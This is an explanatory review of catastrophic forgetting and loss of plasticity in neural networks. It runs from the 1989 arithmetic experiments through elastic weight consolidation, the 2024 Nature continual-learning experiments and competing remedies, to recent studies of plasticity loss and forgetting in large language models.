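# Are loss of plasticity and catastrophic forgetting fundamental barriers to continual learning?

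## Forgetting in neural networks: from the 1989 experiments to elastic weight consolidation

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. It consists of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights store what the network has learned. To train the network, engineers show it examples and score its errors with a formula called the loss. The standard method, backpropagation, computes how a small increase in each weight would change the loss. Gradient descent then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats with more examples.

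Ordinary training depends on shuffling the data. If every small batch is a fair sample of all the data, steps that help with one kind of example at the expense of another tend to cancel out, while changes that help overall accumulate. When training ends, engineers freeze the weights and put the network to use. In continual learning, the data arrive as a changing stream and training has no set end.

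Networks can fail at continual learning in two ways. If a network learns to read handwritten digits, then trains only on letters, and its accuracy on digits collapses, that is catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference. If the network then trains on hundreds of alphabets in turn and learns the next one less well than a freshly initialized copy does, it has lost plasticity, whether or not it can still read digits. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, similarly measure plasticity loss as a decline in how much a model improves on new data under a fixed training budget. The best-known demonstration of plasticity loss is a set of experiments by Dohare and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2024.

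The stability-plasticity dilemma underlies both catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity. It is the tension between keeping old knowledge and taking in new knowledge with the same weights. Freezing the weights prevents forgetting but also stops learning, whereas adjusting them to fit every new example makes the network both learn and forget quickly. But the two failures are not simply a trade-off, because a network can forget its old tasks and also become worse at learning new ones.

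Whether these failures are "fundamental" depends on what the word means. On the strongest reading, they are inherent in neural networks, so any system that stores its knowledge in shared, adjustable weights will have them however it learns. On a weaker reading, they come from standard training, meaning gradient descent on whatever data happen to arrive, and the same network might do well under another procedure. A third reading, partly independent of the other two, is that they stand in the way of general AI. A flaw inherent in networks might not matter if a general AI could do without constant changes to its weights, and a flaw with a known fix might still hold up progress if the fix were impractical. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) made a claim of this third kind in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, when they called the lack of continual-learning algorithms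 "a key barrier to the development of artificial general intelligence".

### The 1989 arithmetic experiment

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen brought forgetting to the field's attention in 1989, and Roger Ratcliff independently found the same thing a year later. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of work, describes McCloskey and Cohen's experiment. They trained a standard backpropagation network on the 17 "ones" addition facts (1+1 through 9+1, and 1+2 through 1+9) until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it only on the 17 "twos" facts. Within one to five passes of the new training, its score on the ones dropped from 100% to 20%. Five passes later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth pass the network answered none of them correctly.

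Researchers expected some interference, since people show it too. In a 1959 experiment, Barnes and Underwood had people learn a list of word pairs and then a second list that paired the same first words with new second words. People forgot the first list gradually and could still recall more than half of it once they had learned the second. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a version of the same task, and it forgot virtually all of the first list before it got any of the second list right.

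The network forgets because different sums share weights. The sums 3+1 and 3+2 activate many of the same units, so their answers depend on many of the same connections. While the network trains on the twos, the loss contains no term for the ones, so a step that improves 3+2 lowers the loss even if it ruins 3+1. O'Reilly and McClelland reduce interference to two factors. It grows with the overlap between the internal patterns for different items and with the learning rate, which sets the size of each step.

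In the early 1990s, French tried to remove the overlap with an algorithm that sharpened the network's internal patterns until only a few units were active for each item. This reduced forgetting as long as there were not too many items to learn. But the sparse patterns also made the network worse at generalizing to new examples, because overlap helps a network generalize. A network that has learned about robins and canaries can make sensible guesses about sparrows because the three share units and weights.

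McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff suspected that forgetting was a fundamental limitation of this type of architecture, but most of the later evidence points to how the networks are trained. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that a network does not forget when it sees old and new examples mixed together, because gradient descent can then find weights that work for both tasks. The network therefore has the capacity for both, and it loses the old task because of the order of training. By 1990 Chris Kortge had blamed the learning rule and reduced interference by changing it so that the largest weight changes fell on the units most responsible for an error. McRae and Hetherington reported in 1993 that the problem disappeared in domains with a lot of internal regularity if the network had first trained on a random sample from the domain. The early studies counted an item as forgotten if any output unit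 strayed too far from its target, but Hetherington and Seidenberg showed that a network that failed this test could often relearn the old items very quickly. French adds that later work found cases in which more had been lost.

### A fast learner that teaches a slow one

Brains cope with sequential experience, even though it causes networks with shared weights to forget. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) used the networks' failure as a clue to how brains do this. They started with evidence from amnesia. Damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, leaves patients barely able to form new memories of facts and events. It also wipes out memories from the weeks, months or sometimes years before the injury, while much older memories survive. This pattern suggests that a memory depends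 on the hippocampus at first, but gradually becomes independent of it.

McClelland and colleagues describe the hippocampus as the teacher of the neocortex, the large outer sheet of the brain that holds general knowledge. On their account, the hippocampus stores an experience quickly, as a sparse pattern that overlaps little with others. It reactivates the pattern during rest, sleep or reminiscence, and each time the pattern reappears in the neocortex, it changes the connections there a little. Because reactivated memories are interleaved with each other and with ongoing experience, the neocortex can learn them without losing what it had already stored.

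They illustrated the benefit with a small network that had learned facts about plants and animals. They then taught it that a penguin is a bird that swims and cannot fly. When they trained it on the penguin facts alone, the network learned them quickly but began to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. Mixing the penguin facts in with the old ones made learning much slower but did almost no damage to what the network already knew.

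The biological evidence was suggestive in 1995 and has since become firmer. Recordings from rats had already shown that hippocampal cells which fired together while an animal explored tended to fire together again in its sleep, though there was little direct evidence that the cortex received the signal. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, cite an experiment in mice in which blocking the output of one hippocampal region after learning impaired the consolidation of the memory. They also amended the theory, because the cortex can learn quickly when new information fits existing knowledge. Brains are not immune to forgetting of this kind either. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again, and the switch back to 40 was no faster than the switch to 8. Rats that had learned both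 intervals together switched between them easily. This closely resembles the networks' behaviour, and it suggests that forgetting is a risk of learning one thing at a time more than a peculiarity of artificial networks.

The corresponding remedy in AI is replay, which mixes old data into new training. Researchers had tried versions of it, called rehearsal, before complementary learning systems theory appeared, and every version reduced forgetting. In 1995 Anthony Robins showed that replay can work even without the old data. He fed random inputs to the trained network, recorded its outputs, and mixed these made-up pairs into the new training. They reduced forgetting, though less than the original data did. French and others then built systems of two networks, one for new material and one for long-term storage, that passed such pairs back and forth. The deep Q-network, with which the AI laboratory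 DeepMind reached human-level scores on many Atari video games, also uses replay. It stores recent play in a buffer and trains on samples from it in mixed order. In remarks carried by Research & Development World, Kumaran, a neuroscientist at DeepMind, credited the theory with inspiring the buffer and compared the buffer to the hippocampus.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues thought replay impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the store of old data would have to grow in proportion. They drew on a different finding from neuroscience: when a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses enlarge and stay enlarged through later learning, and erasing those synapses erases the skill. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), makes the weights that mattered to an old task harder to change, and it keeps no old data.

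Suppose the network has finished task A with weights θ*, and task B comes next. Training on B now minimizes

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

where L_B is the ordinary loss on task B and the sum runs over all the weights. The added term is a form of regularization. It acts like a spring on each weight, with its rest position at the old value, and F_i sets the stiffness of each spring while λ sets how much the old task counts overall.

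F_i comes from the Fisher information matrix. To estimate it, one measures how strongly the log-probability of the network's output on task A responds to a small change in weight i, squares that number, and averages over examples. Near the bottom of task A's loss, F_i matches the second derivative, which measures how sharply the loss curves upward as the weight moves away. A small change in the weight therefore harms performance on task A if F_i is high and has little effect if it is near zero. The justification is Bayesian. The probability distribution over the weights given task A's data serves as the starting assumption for task B. This distribution is intractable, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues replaced it with a bell curve centred on θ* and treated each weight as independent of the rest. They expected good solutions for B near θ* because large networks have many more weights than they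 need, so many settings perform equally well.

Their simpler test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task they scrambled the pixels of every image by one fixed random permutation, producing a series of equally hard problems with different solutions. A network trained with plain gradient descent forgot each permutation as it learned the next. Penalizing changes to every weight equally preserved the first task fairly well but left too little freedom to learn the second. EWC preserved the first task and still learned the second. It continued to work over a long sequence of permutations with only a modest rise in error, whereas earlier methods had managed two. For very different permutations, the network used largely separate weights in its early layers and shared weights near the output, where the ten digit labels are the same in every task.

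In the harder test, an agent played ten Atari games in randomly ordered blocks. Its score on each game was capped at 1, which meant human-level play, so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC the total stayed below 1, because the agent never retained the ability to play more than one game. With EWC it learned several, though it scored lower than ten separate networks trained on one game each. This is good evidence that the penalty helps, but the experiment didn't test the penalty alone. The agent returned to each game several times, and it had a few weights reserved for each game, a module for recognizing which game it was playing, and a replay buffer of recent play for each game. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also found a weakness in F_i. When they disturbed only the weights that F_i marked as irrelevant, the score fell about as much as when they disturbed weights in inverse proportion to their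 importance, so F_i underestimated the importance of some weights.

### What protection costs

The trade-off can be calculated exactly for a network with a single weight, θ. Suppose the old task left θ at 0, and the loss on the new task is ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. The penalty adds ½λFθ². The total loss is lowest where its slope is zero, so (θ − 1) + λFθ = 0, which gives θ = 1/(1 + λF).

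If the weight mattered a great deal to the old task and λF = 9, it moves only to 0.1, and the new loss falls only from 0.5 to about 0.4. If λF = 0.1, the weight moves to about 0.91 and the new loss nearly vanishes. The penalty that keeps the weight near its old value also keeps it from reaching the new one. Replay would face the same conflict, because if the old task's loss really is ½Fθ², training on equal shares of both tasks minimizes the same sum as EWC with λ = 1. A single weight cannot satisfy both tasks, but a large network often can by moving weights that the old task hardly uses, and EWC is a way to find them.

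The supply of such weights is finite, though. F_i is never negative, so each spring can only stay as stiff as it was or get stiffer as tasks accumulate. If λ = 1 and every task adds an importance of 1 to our single weight, then after nine tasks the weight will move only a tenth of the way towards the best value for the next task, and after 99 tasks only a hundredth. Here the engineer has chosen to give up plasticity to protect earlier tasks. The loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues studied is stranger, because it occurs without any such protection.

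The main criticism of EWC applies from the third task on. Kirkpatrick and colleagues described adding a separate penalty for each finished task, centred on the weights at the end of that task. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, pointed out that this counts early tasks twice, because the weights at the end of task B already reflect the penalty for task A. Take the single weight again, with A's optimum at 0, B's at 1, and both equally important. After B it sits at 0.5, the right compromise. During task C, two separate penalties centred on 0 and 0.5 would draw it towards 0.25, which favours A. Huszár proposed a single penalty instead, centred on the latest weights, with the importances added up. This needs no more storage as tasks accumulate, but the penalty still grows stiffer. He conceded that tuning λ to give later tasks more weight could hide the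 bias in experiments. In a reply published in 2018, Kirkpatrick and colleagues accepted that the two versions differ beyond two tasks and defended their own as empirically valid.

In a replication on permuted and rotated digits, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025) found that networks trained with EWC forgot far less than unprotected ones and learned new tasks slightly less efficiently, but it did not compare EWC with replay. A recent review, *Sustainable Federated Continual Learning for environmental monitoring*, reports that penalties like EWC's break down as tasks become more dissimilar, whereas replay improves retention but requires more storage and computation and reduces privacy.

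This matters less to a developer who has kept the old data anyway. Han, Park and colleagues (2026) observe in *FIRE* that most large general-purpose models train on growing datasets whose earlier parts remain available. They conclude that loss of plasticity is the central difficulty for these models.

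## The 2024 Nature experiments on loss of plasticity and the competing remedies

Researchers had seen signs of plasticity loss before the *Nature* experiments. In 2020, Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams found that a network trained first on part of a dataset and then on all of it can end up less accurate than one trained on all of it from the start. In the *Nature* paper *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) trained networks with ordinary backpropagation on thousands of successive tasks to see how far the decline would go.

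### Image tasks and a simulated ant

Dohare and colleagues turned 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of two-way choices, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each pair, the network went through 1,200 small training images 250 times and then classified 200 new ones. It kept its weights for the next pair, except those leading into the two output units, which the researchers reset to zero. Later tasks were no harder on average than early ones, and the researchers tested only the current pair, so a fall in accuracy meant that the network was getting worse at learning rather than forgetting earlier pairs.

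An earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), reported 89% accuracy on an early task and 77% on the 2,000th. The *Nature* version gives the early figure as up to 88%. A linear network, which has no hidden layers, also scores about 77%, so by the 2,000th task the hidden layers were adding almost nothing. The network could still learn, since guessing would give 50%, but it made about twice as many errors as on the early task. With the highest of the three learning rates shown, the network did best on the first two tasks and then fell below the linear network. With the lower rates, it improved at first and declined later.

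The second test used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. An 18-layer network started with five classes and received five more at a time, while still training on the old ones. The problem gets harder as classes accumulate, so Dohare and colleagues compared the network at each stage with one trained from scratch on the same classes. At first the older network was ahead, because its earlier learning helped. After 40 classes it fell behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. Removing batch normalization, a standard technique that rescales the signals between layers, lowers a network's accuracy by about the same amount. The network already had batch normalization and mild L2 regularization, a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero.

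The early advantage limits how widely the result applies. Many developers train a network once on a large dataset and then adjust it a few times for particular uses. Dohare and colleagues expect methods that preserve plasticity to help little in such cases, because plasticity loss builds up over many tasks.

The third test used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The program controlled the eight joints of a simulated ant and earned reward mainly for moving forward. Every 2 million steps, the researchers changed the friction between the ant's feet and the floor, so the ant had to adapt its gait. With PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, the ant walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. Part of this decline came from the default settings of Adam, the variant of gradient descent that PPO used, which allowed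 sudden large changes to the weights. Better settings helped, but performance still declined after the first two changes.

The ant also failed when the friction stayed constant. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps, when such experiments usually stop, and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. A reinforcement-learning program receives different data as its behaviour changes, even if its environment doesn't. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse to both catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity, because the program forgot a good way of walking and then could not learn one again.

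### What changes inside the network

Only the learner's weights differed between the first task and the last, so the cause of the lost plasticity had to be in the weights. To look for it, Dohare and colleagues trained networks on 800 permuted versions of MNIST, the scrambled-digit problem that Kirkpatrick and colleagues had used to test elastic weight consolidation.

As accuracy fell, the number of dead units rose. Most of the networks used ReLU units, which output the sum of their weighted inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the sum is negative for every example, the unit is dead, meaning that it always outputs zero and its incoming weights receive no gradient and stop changing. At one learning rate, up to a quarter of the units were dead after 800 tasks. The other weights kept growing, which tends to slow gradient descent by making the loss much steeper in some directions than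 in others.

The units also became more alike. Dohare and colleagues measured this with the effective rank of each layer. They recorded the layer's outputs for 2,000 examples in a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary in each of several independent directions. If p_k is the k-th singular value divided by the sum of them all, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k)

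A layer's effective rank is 4 if it has four equally important directions, and about 1.2 if one direction accounts for 97% of the total and three others for 1% each. A layer with a low effective rank has few distinct features to use in learning the next task.

The decline appeared in networks with 100 to 10,000 units per layer, although the larger ones lost less over the 150 tasks of that comparison. With Adam, the decline was much worse than with plain gradient descent, and about 60% of the units died. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also made the decline worse but didn't worsen any of the three signs, so those signs cannot fully explain it.

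These signs are also unreliable gauges of plasticity. In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) constructed a network whose hidden layer has a high rank but which cannot learn a particular task. The task requires different outputs for two inputs, but every hidden unit responds identically to both, and because the output weights are zero, no gradient reaches the hidden layer to separate them. This example is artificial, but Wang and colleagues also saved real networks at many points in training and checked how often each sign identified which of two saved networks would improve more with another training step. On permuted digits, effective rank was right 86% of the time, but the share of active units was right only 35% of the time, worse than chance. A measure based on the strength and consistency of the gradient was right 91% of the time.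 On a simpler problem, the gradient measure was right 99% of the time and effective rank 70%.

### Continual backpropagation

A new network starts with small random weights, and ordinary training uses up the variety they provide. The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, continual backpropagation, keeps supplying more. After each ordinary gradient step, it does the following in every hidden layer:

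1. It updates a utility score, u, for each unit. If h is the unit's output and the w_k are its outgoing weights, the new score is 0.99u + 0.01|h|Σ|w_k|. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 is currently contributing 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If its score was 0.1, it rises to 0.102. Units that are silent or have weak connections drift towards zero.
2. It sets aside the young units. A new unit has had no time to become useful, so the algorithm cannot replace it until it has been through a fixed number of updates, which was 100 in the ImageNet test and 1,000 in the CIFAR-100 test.
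3. It multiplies the number of mature units by a small replacement rate and adds the result to a running count.
4. When the count passes one, it replaces the mature unit with the lowest score and subtracts one from the count. The new unit's incoming weights come from the same random distribution as at the start of training. Its outgoing weights are zero, so at first it has no effect on the network's output. Gradient descent then builds up those weights if the unit's signal helps.

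In the CIFAR-100 test, the last hidden layer had 512 units and the replacement rate was 0.00001. If all the units are mature, each update adds 0.00512 to the count of units due for replacement, so the algorithm replaces one unit about every 200 updates. During training on the first five classes, that meant one replacement every eight passes through the data. Over the whole run of about a million updates, it adds up to some 5,400 replacements, roughly ten times the number of units in the layer.

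Continual backpropagation removed the whole deficit on CIFAR-100 and maintained plasticity for 5,000 tasks on ImageNet. Its accuracy on ImageNet was only slightly better than that of a freshly initialized network, but on the 5,000th task it reached its best accuracy after ten passes through the data, whereas a fresh network needed about 125, so earlier learning was still speeding up later learning. In reinforcement learning, continual backpropagation with a little L2 regularization kept the ant at constant friction improving for all 50 million steps, though results were sensitive to the replacement rate.

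Dohare and colleagues conclude that sustained deep learning "requires a random, non-gradient component". They also write that plasticity loss is "not inherent in artificial neural networks". The two statements are compatible if standard training causes the loss, and the experiments support that explanation well, since the same networks kept their plasticity under a modified procedure. But "requires" is too strong, because the ImageNet network continued to improve for at least 5,000 tasks with L2 regularization, which adds no randomness.

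### Rival remedies

L2 regularization did less well elsewhere. On permuted digits, it slowed the decline without stopping it. On the ant with constant friction, it kept the network's weights too small for the program to settle on a good way of walking. Shrink and Perturb, which Ash and Adams introduced, shrinks all the weights and adds a little random noise to them. It almost eliminated the loss of plasticity on permuted digits and reduced it on CIFAR-100, but was hardly better than L2 on the ant. Both methods helped only within a narrow range of settings. An online form of batch normalization raised accuracy on the early digit tasks, but accuracy then fell more sharply than with plain backpropagation.

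Another method, ReDo, resets "dormant" units, whose average output is far below that of the rest of their layer. On the ant task, it did much better than standard PPO but worse than L2 alone. Dohare and colleagues call this comparison preliminary.

Ash returned to the subject with Arthur Juliani in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). On-policy algorithms, such as PPO, learn only from experience gathered with their current behaviour. Juliani and Ash found that plasticity loss was pervasive when the environment shifted. Several remedies from other settings failed, and some did worse than no remedy. "Regenerative" methods helped consistently, both in simple grid worlds and in harder video games. One such method, regenerative regularization, pulls the weights towards their initial values instead of towards zero.

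FIRE, which Han and colleagues proposed in 2026, resets whole layers when new data arrive. It replaces each weight matrix W with the closest matrix W̃ that satisfies W̃ᵀW̃ = I, so that W̃ neither stretches nor shrinks signals. If W multiplies signals by 4 in one direction and by 0.1 in another, FIRE keeps the directions but sets both factors to 1. Choosing the closest such matrix preserves as much as possible of what the layer had learned. The exact solution is W(WᵀW)^(−1/2), and a quick approximation adds less than 1% to training time. Han and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that such weights limit the number of dormant units and keep the rank high. FIRE adds no randomness either, which is further evidence that plasticity does not depend on it.

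Han and colleagues tested FIRE on growing image datasets, with the old data still available. FIRE beat or roughly matched the best alternatives, although DASH, which shrinks weights selectively, did better in one test on a small vision transformer. Regenerative regularization learned more slowly, and Shrink and Perturb generally did worse than FIRE. Continual backpropagation and ReDo did poorly overall.

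The contrast with the *Nature* results may come from a difference between two kinds of plasticity, the ability to fit new training data and the ability to generalize from them to unseen examples. Dohare and colleagues say they mostly studied the first, while Han and colleagues judged methods mainly by the second and argue that resetting units does little to improve it. This difference cannot fully explain the contrast, because the CIFAR-100 test in *Nature* also measured accuracy on unseen images, and continual backpropagation solved it. The architectures also differed, and each group's own method performed best in its own tests, so it is too early to rank the methods.

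### Does gradual change prevent the loss?

The image tests in *Nature* switch suddenly from one problem to the next, but many real changes are gradual, as when a word such as "sick" gains a new meaning while people still use the old one. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) tested how much of the plasticity loss comes from sudden switches. They trained a network to memorize random labels for MNIST images, then replaced the labels with new random ones for each later task. The network used layer normalization, another proposed remedy for plasticity loss, which rescales the signals within each layer. Even so, its training accuracy fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks.

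Liu and Mou then spread each change over 50 small steps. The target for each image shifted gradually from the old label to an even mixture of all ten digits, then to the new label. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect, with a slight decline after the 35th task. When they made the change in two steps, the loss of plasticity was smaller than with a sudden switch but still substantial. In other tests, they gradually replaced old data with new data, which also preserved plasticity.

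Their explanation is that after a sudden change, the old weights may be in a region of the loss function from which gradient descent reaches only poor solutions. If the change is slow, the weights can follow a good solution as it moves. Liu and Mou prove that this works when each small step slightly rotates or stretches the loss function. But that assumption guarantees that an equally good solution always exists nearby, which may not be true of real changes.

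The finding weakens the *Nature* experiments as a guide to how much plasticity a real system would lose, but it does less damage to the claim that standard training loses plasticity. Liu and Mou did not test the ImageNet series or reinforcement learning, and the ant's performance collapsed even when its environment stayed the same. Dohare and colleagues also ran a small test with slow change, in which one bit of the input flipped at regular intervals while the rule linking inputs to outputs stayed fixed. The network did well at first, but its errors then rose with all six types of unit they tried. It had only five hidden units, so the result is weak evidence about large networks, but it does show that slow change does not always prevent loss of plasticity.

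Gradual change has practical limits as a remedy. An engineer must store old data in order to fade them out, which makes the method a form of replay. The engineer must also be able to hold back the new task during the transition, which isn't possible when a robot has just arrived in an unfamiliar building.

### Sutton and Javed's proposed cure

Most of these remedies are meant to preserve the ability to learn and do not solve forgetting. Dohare and colleagues say that continual backpropagation "does not tackle the forgetting problem". Its utility score measures only what a unit contributes on current data, so the algorithm is likely to replace a unit that was vital to an old task but contributes little now.

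Sutton nevertheless called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He spoke alongside Khurram Javed, a former student with whom he founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Their proposed cure has two parts.

The first is a separate step size, or learning rate, for each weight, learned as training proceeds. If two weights have step sizes of 0.1 and 0.0001, the same gradient changes the first weight a thousand times as much as the second. If most weights have tiny step sizes, a new example leaves most of the old knowledge intact. Elastic weight consolidation sets how strongly it protects each weight only at the end of each task, whereas learned step sizes could adjust throughout a continuous stream of data.

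The second part is to keep generating new units and testing them. Sutton argues that gradient descent alone is too slow, because it moves only in directions already known to help. Continual backpropagation adds random new units, and ordinary backpropagation tests them. This would supply the capacity for new learning that tiny step sizes take away. The two parts could conflict, though, since a tiny step size does not protect a weight if the algorithm replaces the whole unit. Dohare and colleagues suggest a utility score with a longer memory, which would reflect a unit's past usefulness.

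Javed does not think that developers could simply apply these algorithms to an existing language model. The algorithms learn how to learn while they acquire knowledge, so he would train a model with them from scratch. Testing the idea at the scale of current models would therefore be expensive.

The *Nature* experiments, which covered 5,000 image tasks and up to 100 million steps of simulated movement, support the second part of the cure as a way to preserve plasticity. The networks were far smaller than a large language model, and the experiments did not test whether learned step sizes prevent forgetting or whether the two parts work together. Sutton said that he and Javed hope to combine them successfully in the next couple of years. In the longer term, they want to build a system with a trillion weights that keeps learning on 20 watts, which Javed concedes is impossible with current technology.

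## Forgetting and loss of plasticity in large language models

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of examples, so that it follows instructions or does a particular job, and freeze its weights. The *Nature* experiments used far smaller networks and artificial series of tasks, so it was unclear whether language models would lose plasticity in the same way.

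### Eight languages in rotation

The most direct test comes from the AI company Zyphra. In June 2026, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reported on eight models with 5 million to 314 million parameters (mostly weights), excluding those that represent the vocabulary. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then on as much Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, before returning to English. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy. The main training never included Vietnamese, so this tested how well the model could learn something new.

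At first, practice on the other languages helped most of the models to learn Vietnamese. Sooner or later, though, the trend reversed at every size. The turning point came after 6 tasks for the smallest model and 118 for the largest, where a task is one 5-billion-token block. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a power law to the eight turning points:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

Here P is the number of parameters and T is the number of tasks before plasticity starts to fall. T is about 360 tasks (1.8 trillion tokens) for a model with 1 billion parameters, and about 1,800 tasks (9 trillion tokens) for one with 7 billion. Doubling P multiplies T by 2^0.8269, or about 1.77.

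Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale delays loss of plasticity with diminishing returns and cannot prevent it. The delay is well supported, but the diminishing returns are less certain because they depend on the power law's exponent being below 1. The exponent's standard error is 0.10, and with only eight models the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.58 to 1.08, so the onset may grow in proportion to size. The fit is also loose, since it predicts an onset of 32 tasks for the 53-million-parameter model, whose observed onset was 54. A power law gives every model a finite onset, so fitting one assumes that scale cannot prevent the loss. The evidence for that claim is that all eight models lost plasticity, but the largest was tiny by current standards.

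If the law holds, some models in use have already passed the onset. It predicts an onset at about 10 trillion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion. But the onset is the point where further training starts to hurt. The 27-million-parameter model reached it after 80 billion tokens, but took 320 billion to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been after the first cycle. The effect is also small. Changing which language came just before the Vietnamese test changed the score by up to 2%, which was often enough to hide the loss of plasticity. In the *Nature* image experiments, by contrast, the network's error rate doubled.

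The three smallest models also lost plasticity when Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained them on a constant mixture of the eight languages. All three eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its starting point after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages were rotated. Sudden switches between languages may speed up the loss, but they are not necessary for it. This is stronger evidence against standard training than the image experiments, though it comes from very small models.

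The cause remains unknown. The weights tended to grow and many units became dormant, including more than 95% of those in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model, but neither change consistently matched the decline. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues discuss several remedies, including continual backpropagation, but tested none. Their study is also not fully independent of the *Nature* work, because Hernandez-Garcia co-wrote both.

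One remedy they discuss is stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. They used the customary setting of 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different settings, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. The best settings for reasoning tasks were 1.0 after a standard amount of pretraining and 0.3 after seven times as much. In the longer runs, the model with a setting of 0.3 was worse at predicting text before fine-tuning but better at the new tasks afterwards. A developer who judges models only by pretraining loss could choose a less adaptable one. Han, Bordt and colleagues did not test whether stronger decay delays the onset that Zyphra measured.

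### Can a model have too much pretraining?

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in a larger model. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always helped. After fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on following instructions, and about 2% lower on general benchmarks, than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such drop at up to 3 trillion tokens.

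Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that both results are consistent with their law. For the smaller model, the law predicts onset at 1.8 trillion tokens, and Springer and colleagues saw the decline beyond 2.5 trillion. For the larger models, the law predicts onset at 9 trillion tokens, so 3 trillion is too few to test the prediction.

Springer and colleagues think that long pretraining makes a model fragile, and they show how this can happen in a simple linear network. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also makes later random changes to the weights raise the loss by an extra cσ, where c depends on the size of the changes. If c is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4, and the later changes add back 1. Learning a feature of strength 0.2 lowers the loss by only 0.04, and the later changes add 0.1. The network learns strong features first,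 so beyond some point each new feature leaves the loss higher after the weights change than if the network hadn't learned it.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) offers a different explanation. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. Rofin and colleagues found that this leaves a model in a "sharper" region of the loss, where a small change to the weights alters its predictions more. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the point in pretraining when its developers began to lower the learning rate. On this account, overtrained models are more plastic, since they learn new things and forget old ones more readily.

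The drop on general benchmarks would then be forgetting, but the drop on instruction-following, which the model had just trained on, looks more like lost plasticity. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. A falling learning rate can't explain the Zyphra results, because those models trained at a constant rate after a short warm-up.

### Do larger models forget less?

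The evidence is mixed on whether larger models forget less. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that larger models consistently retained more. When researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on some language pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model lost much less of its ability on other pairs than the 0.5-billion-parameter one. But *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) summarizes a study by Yun Luo and others in which larger models forgot more. *CapTrack* (2026), which compared models from several families on many abilities, found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting.

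Part of the conflict may come from how much new training each model receives for its size. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained English-centred models on 40 million tokens of Korean and measured how much their loss rose on English text and code. Loss rose by 3.1 in a model with 160 million parameters and by only 0.1 in one with 12 billion, but the larger model received far less training per parameter. In a longer run, the 12-billion-parameter model's forgetting grew from 0.044 at 40 million tokens to 0.076 at 160 million. Han, Song and Park conclude that forgetting in large models is "deferred rather than absent", and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues say much the same of plasticity loss.

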